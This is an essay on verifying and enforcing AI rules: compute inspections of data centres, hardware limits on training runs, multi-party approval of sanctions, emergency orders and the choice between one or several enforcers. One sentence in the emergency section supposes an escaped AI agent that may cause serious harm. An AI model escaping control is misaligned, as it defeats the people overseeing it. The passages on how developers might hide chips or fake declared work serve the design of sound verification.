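Officials cannot misuse information they never receive. In cryptography, a zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a claim without learning anything else about the data behind it. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) considers whether an employer could use such a proof to check an AI's assessment of a worker's fitness for duty without learning the private details behind it. Ideally, the check would also take much less work than the original computation, but earlier research has found limits on such shortcuts even when the check need not protect privacy.

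For large data centres, Baker and colleagues describe methods that could be less exact but still keep most of the developer's secrets. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations, and a developer has 10,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100. An inspection might work like this:

1. The developer declares how it used the chips over 30 days and stores the code, data and intermediate versions of each model in a secure room.
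2. Computers in that room repeat random segments of the declared training. The inspectors' side supplies and operates the computers, and the developer controls what information leaves the room. If 5% of the segments are false, 60 random checks have about a 95% chance of catching at least one.
3. Power meters and devices that record traffic between chips show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity. Running continuously, the chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the declaration explains only 6 million, the other 1.2 million would be enough for about 2 × 10^24 operations at half speed, twice the limit.
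4. The inspectors learn whether the declaration passed and how much activity remains unexplained, but they never take away the model or its data.

A developer might be able to fake results that it never computed, so the secure computers would also have to test for that. Meters in a declared data centre cannot reveal a hidden one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device for recording a data centre's traffic but leaves undeclared chips to other methods. Inspectors would need to track chips from the factory or rely on satellites, spies and whistleblowers.

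Much of the technology is also unfinished. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those most useful for checking compliance with a treaty are the least mature. It cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In the meantime, laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on companies' own figures for the computing power they use. Security features on chips also have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Ansari thinks governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspections do, rather than hardware that nobody can tamper with.

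Some of these devices could also enforce the rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a processor that would block any operation that takes a training run over a fixed limit. This would prevent breaches without inspectors having to look for them, but whoever could lower the limit might be able to stop a rival's work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that people could misuse verification tools. Baker and colleagues suggest letting the inspected side license its own chips, with inspectors able to see every licence but not refuse one. If a device has an off-switch, they suggest requiring several parties to approve switching it off.

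### The cost of several approvals

Requiring several approvals prevents many abuses but also blocks sanctions that an enforcer ought to impose. Suppose each body wrongly approves an abusive sanction with probability 0.2 and rightly approves a warranted one with probability 0.9. If k bodies judge independently and all of them have to agree, the chances are:

abusive sanction passes = 0.2^k

warranted sanction passes = 0.9^k

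| Approvals required | Abusive sanctions that pass | Warranted sanctions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 4% | 81% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.8% | 72.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 59% |
| 2 of 3 | 10.4% | 97.2% |

Suppose an enforcer proposes 100 warranted sanctions and 10 abusive ones. Requiring three approvals instead of one would prevent about two abuses on average but lose 17 warranted sanctions. This would be worthwhile only if an abuse were at least roughly nine times as harmful as a missed sanction. An order to shut down a newspaper's AI system may well meet that threshold, but a small fine for a late report probably would not. Requiring two approvals out of three would block more abuses and lose fewer warranted sanctions than relying on a single body, though far more abuses would pass than if all three had to agree.

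These figures depend on the bodies judging independently. Suppose the same president appointed the heads of all three, and in 10% of abusive cases they all approve out of loyalty. In the other cases they judge independently, and each approves with probability 1/9. Each body still approves 20% of abusive sanctions overall, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the share that all three approve rises from 0.8% to 10.1%. Adding more bodies with the same loyalty cannot bring that share below 10%.

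Honest bodies can make the same mistake if they rely on the same evidence. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, authorities around the world had relied largely on American certification when they approved the aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees. Three bodies would have the same weakness if they all approved a sanction based on one agency's test of a model, even if their members had no contact with each other.

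An overseer could test whether the three bodies are independent by sending each one some invented cases without identifying them as invented. If all three approved the same abusive sanctions far more often than expected from their separate error rates, they would be less independent than they appeared. Making them independent would probably require different appointing authorities, separate budgets and some separate testing, all of which take money and time.

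### Acting before approval in an emergency

Collecting approvals can take too long. If an escaped agent has a 10% chance each day of causing serious harm, it has a 41% chance of doing so during a five-day wait. An enforcer could instead act first and justify itself afterwards, but then the company it acts against can lose customers before a judge hears the case.

Under American safety law, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order people out of the mine at once, and the operator can challenge the order afterwards. In most other workplaces, an inspector cannot close the site, and the Labor Department has to ask a judge for an order. A mine could collapse while an inspector waited for a judge, but the power to empty a workplace on the spot also lets an inspector disrupt a business without good reason.

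An enforcer could reasonably order a short pause in an AI test before any review, because the developer can resume if the enforcer was wrong. Destroying a model's weights or bombing a data centre is poorly suited to review after the fact, since no later ruling can undo it. MIRI's draft treaty would review such attacks only afterwards, which is a serious weakness.

Emergency orders should lapse unless a court confirms them. Under a 72-hour limit, the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic would have expired after three days instead of 18 unless the department had persuaded a judge. A developer that earns €20 billion a year would still lose about €164 million in three days without sales, so an enforcer could still use the threat of an emergency order to win concessions.

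The enforcer might also issue a new order whenever an old one expired, or treat routine cases as emergencies. A court could demand new evidence for a second order, and the enforcer could publish how often judges rejected its emergency claims. Neither measure would help much if judges were too afraid of a catastrophe to refuse an order. A judge may be blamed for a disaster after wrongly ending a pause, but the harm from wrongly extending one is much harder to see.

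### One strong agency or several weaker ones

The best argument for a single agency is that it can employ enough experts and resist a powerful company. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety, despite pressure from the company that wanted to sell it. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in countries that had allowed it. AI experts are scarce, and dividing the 36 people in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit among four agencies would leave each with nine. Voters would also know whom to blame if a single agency failed.

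Having several enforcers offers protection when one of them is slow or captured. After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after that. The United States, whose regulator had certified the aircraft, grounded it on 13 March. Passengers in China and the EU did not have to wait for the American regulator to admit a problem with its own decision.

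*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power alongside people, states and companies, and proposes that all four check one another under a federal system. The design assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, so it offers little guidance for a treaty with China. It's also doubtful that an AI system could independently check the company that trains it.

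Several enforcers may detect more breaches than one, but they can also punish more people unfairly. If three enforcers each had an independent 40% chance of noticing a breach, at least one would notice it 78% of the time. But if each could impose sanctions alone and had an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving an abusive request, an official who asked all three to punish a critic would succeed about 49% of the time.

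It makes sense to let more bodies investigate AI companies than punish them. A national agency, states and independent evaluators could all look for breaches and bring cases, but a serious sanction would need approval from a tribunal that none of them controlled. If one investigator refused to act, another could still bring a case, and an overeager investigator could not shut a company down alone. The tribunal would become the most valuable body to capture, so different branches of government should choose its judges for long, fixed terms.
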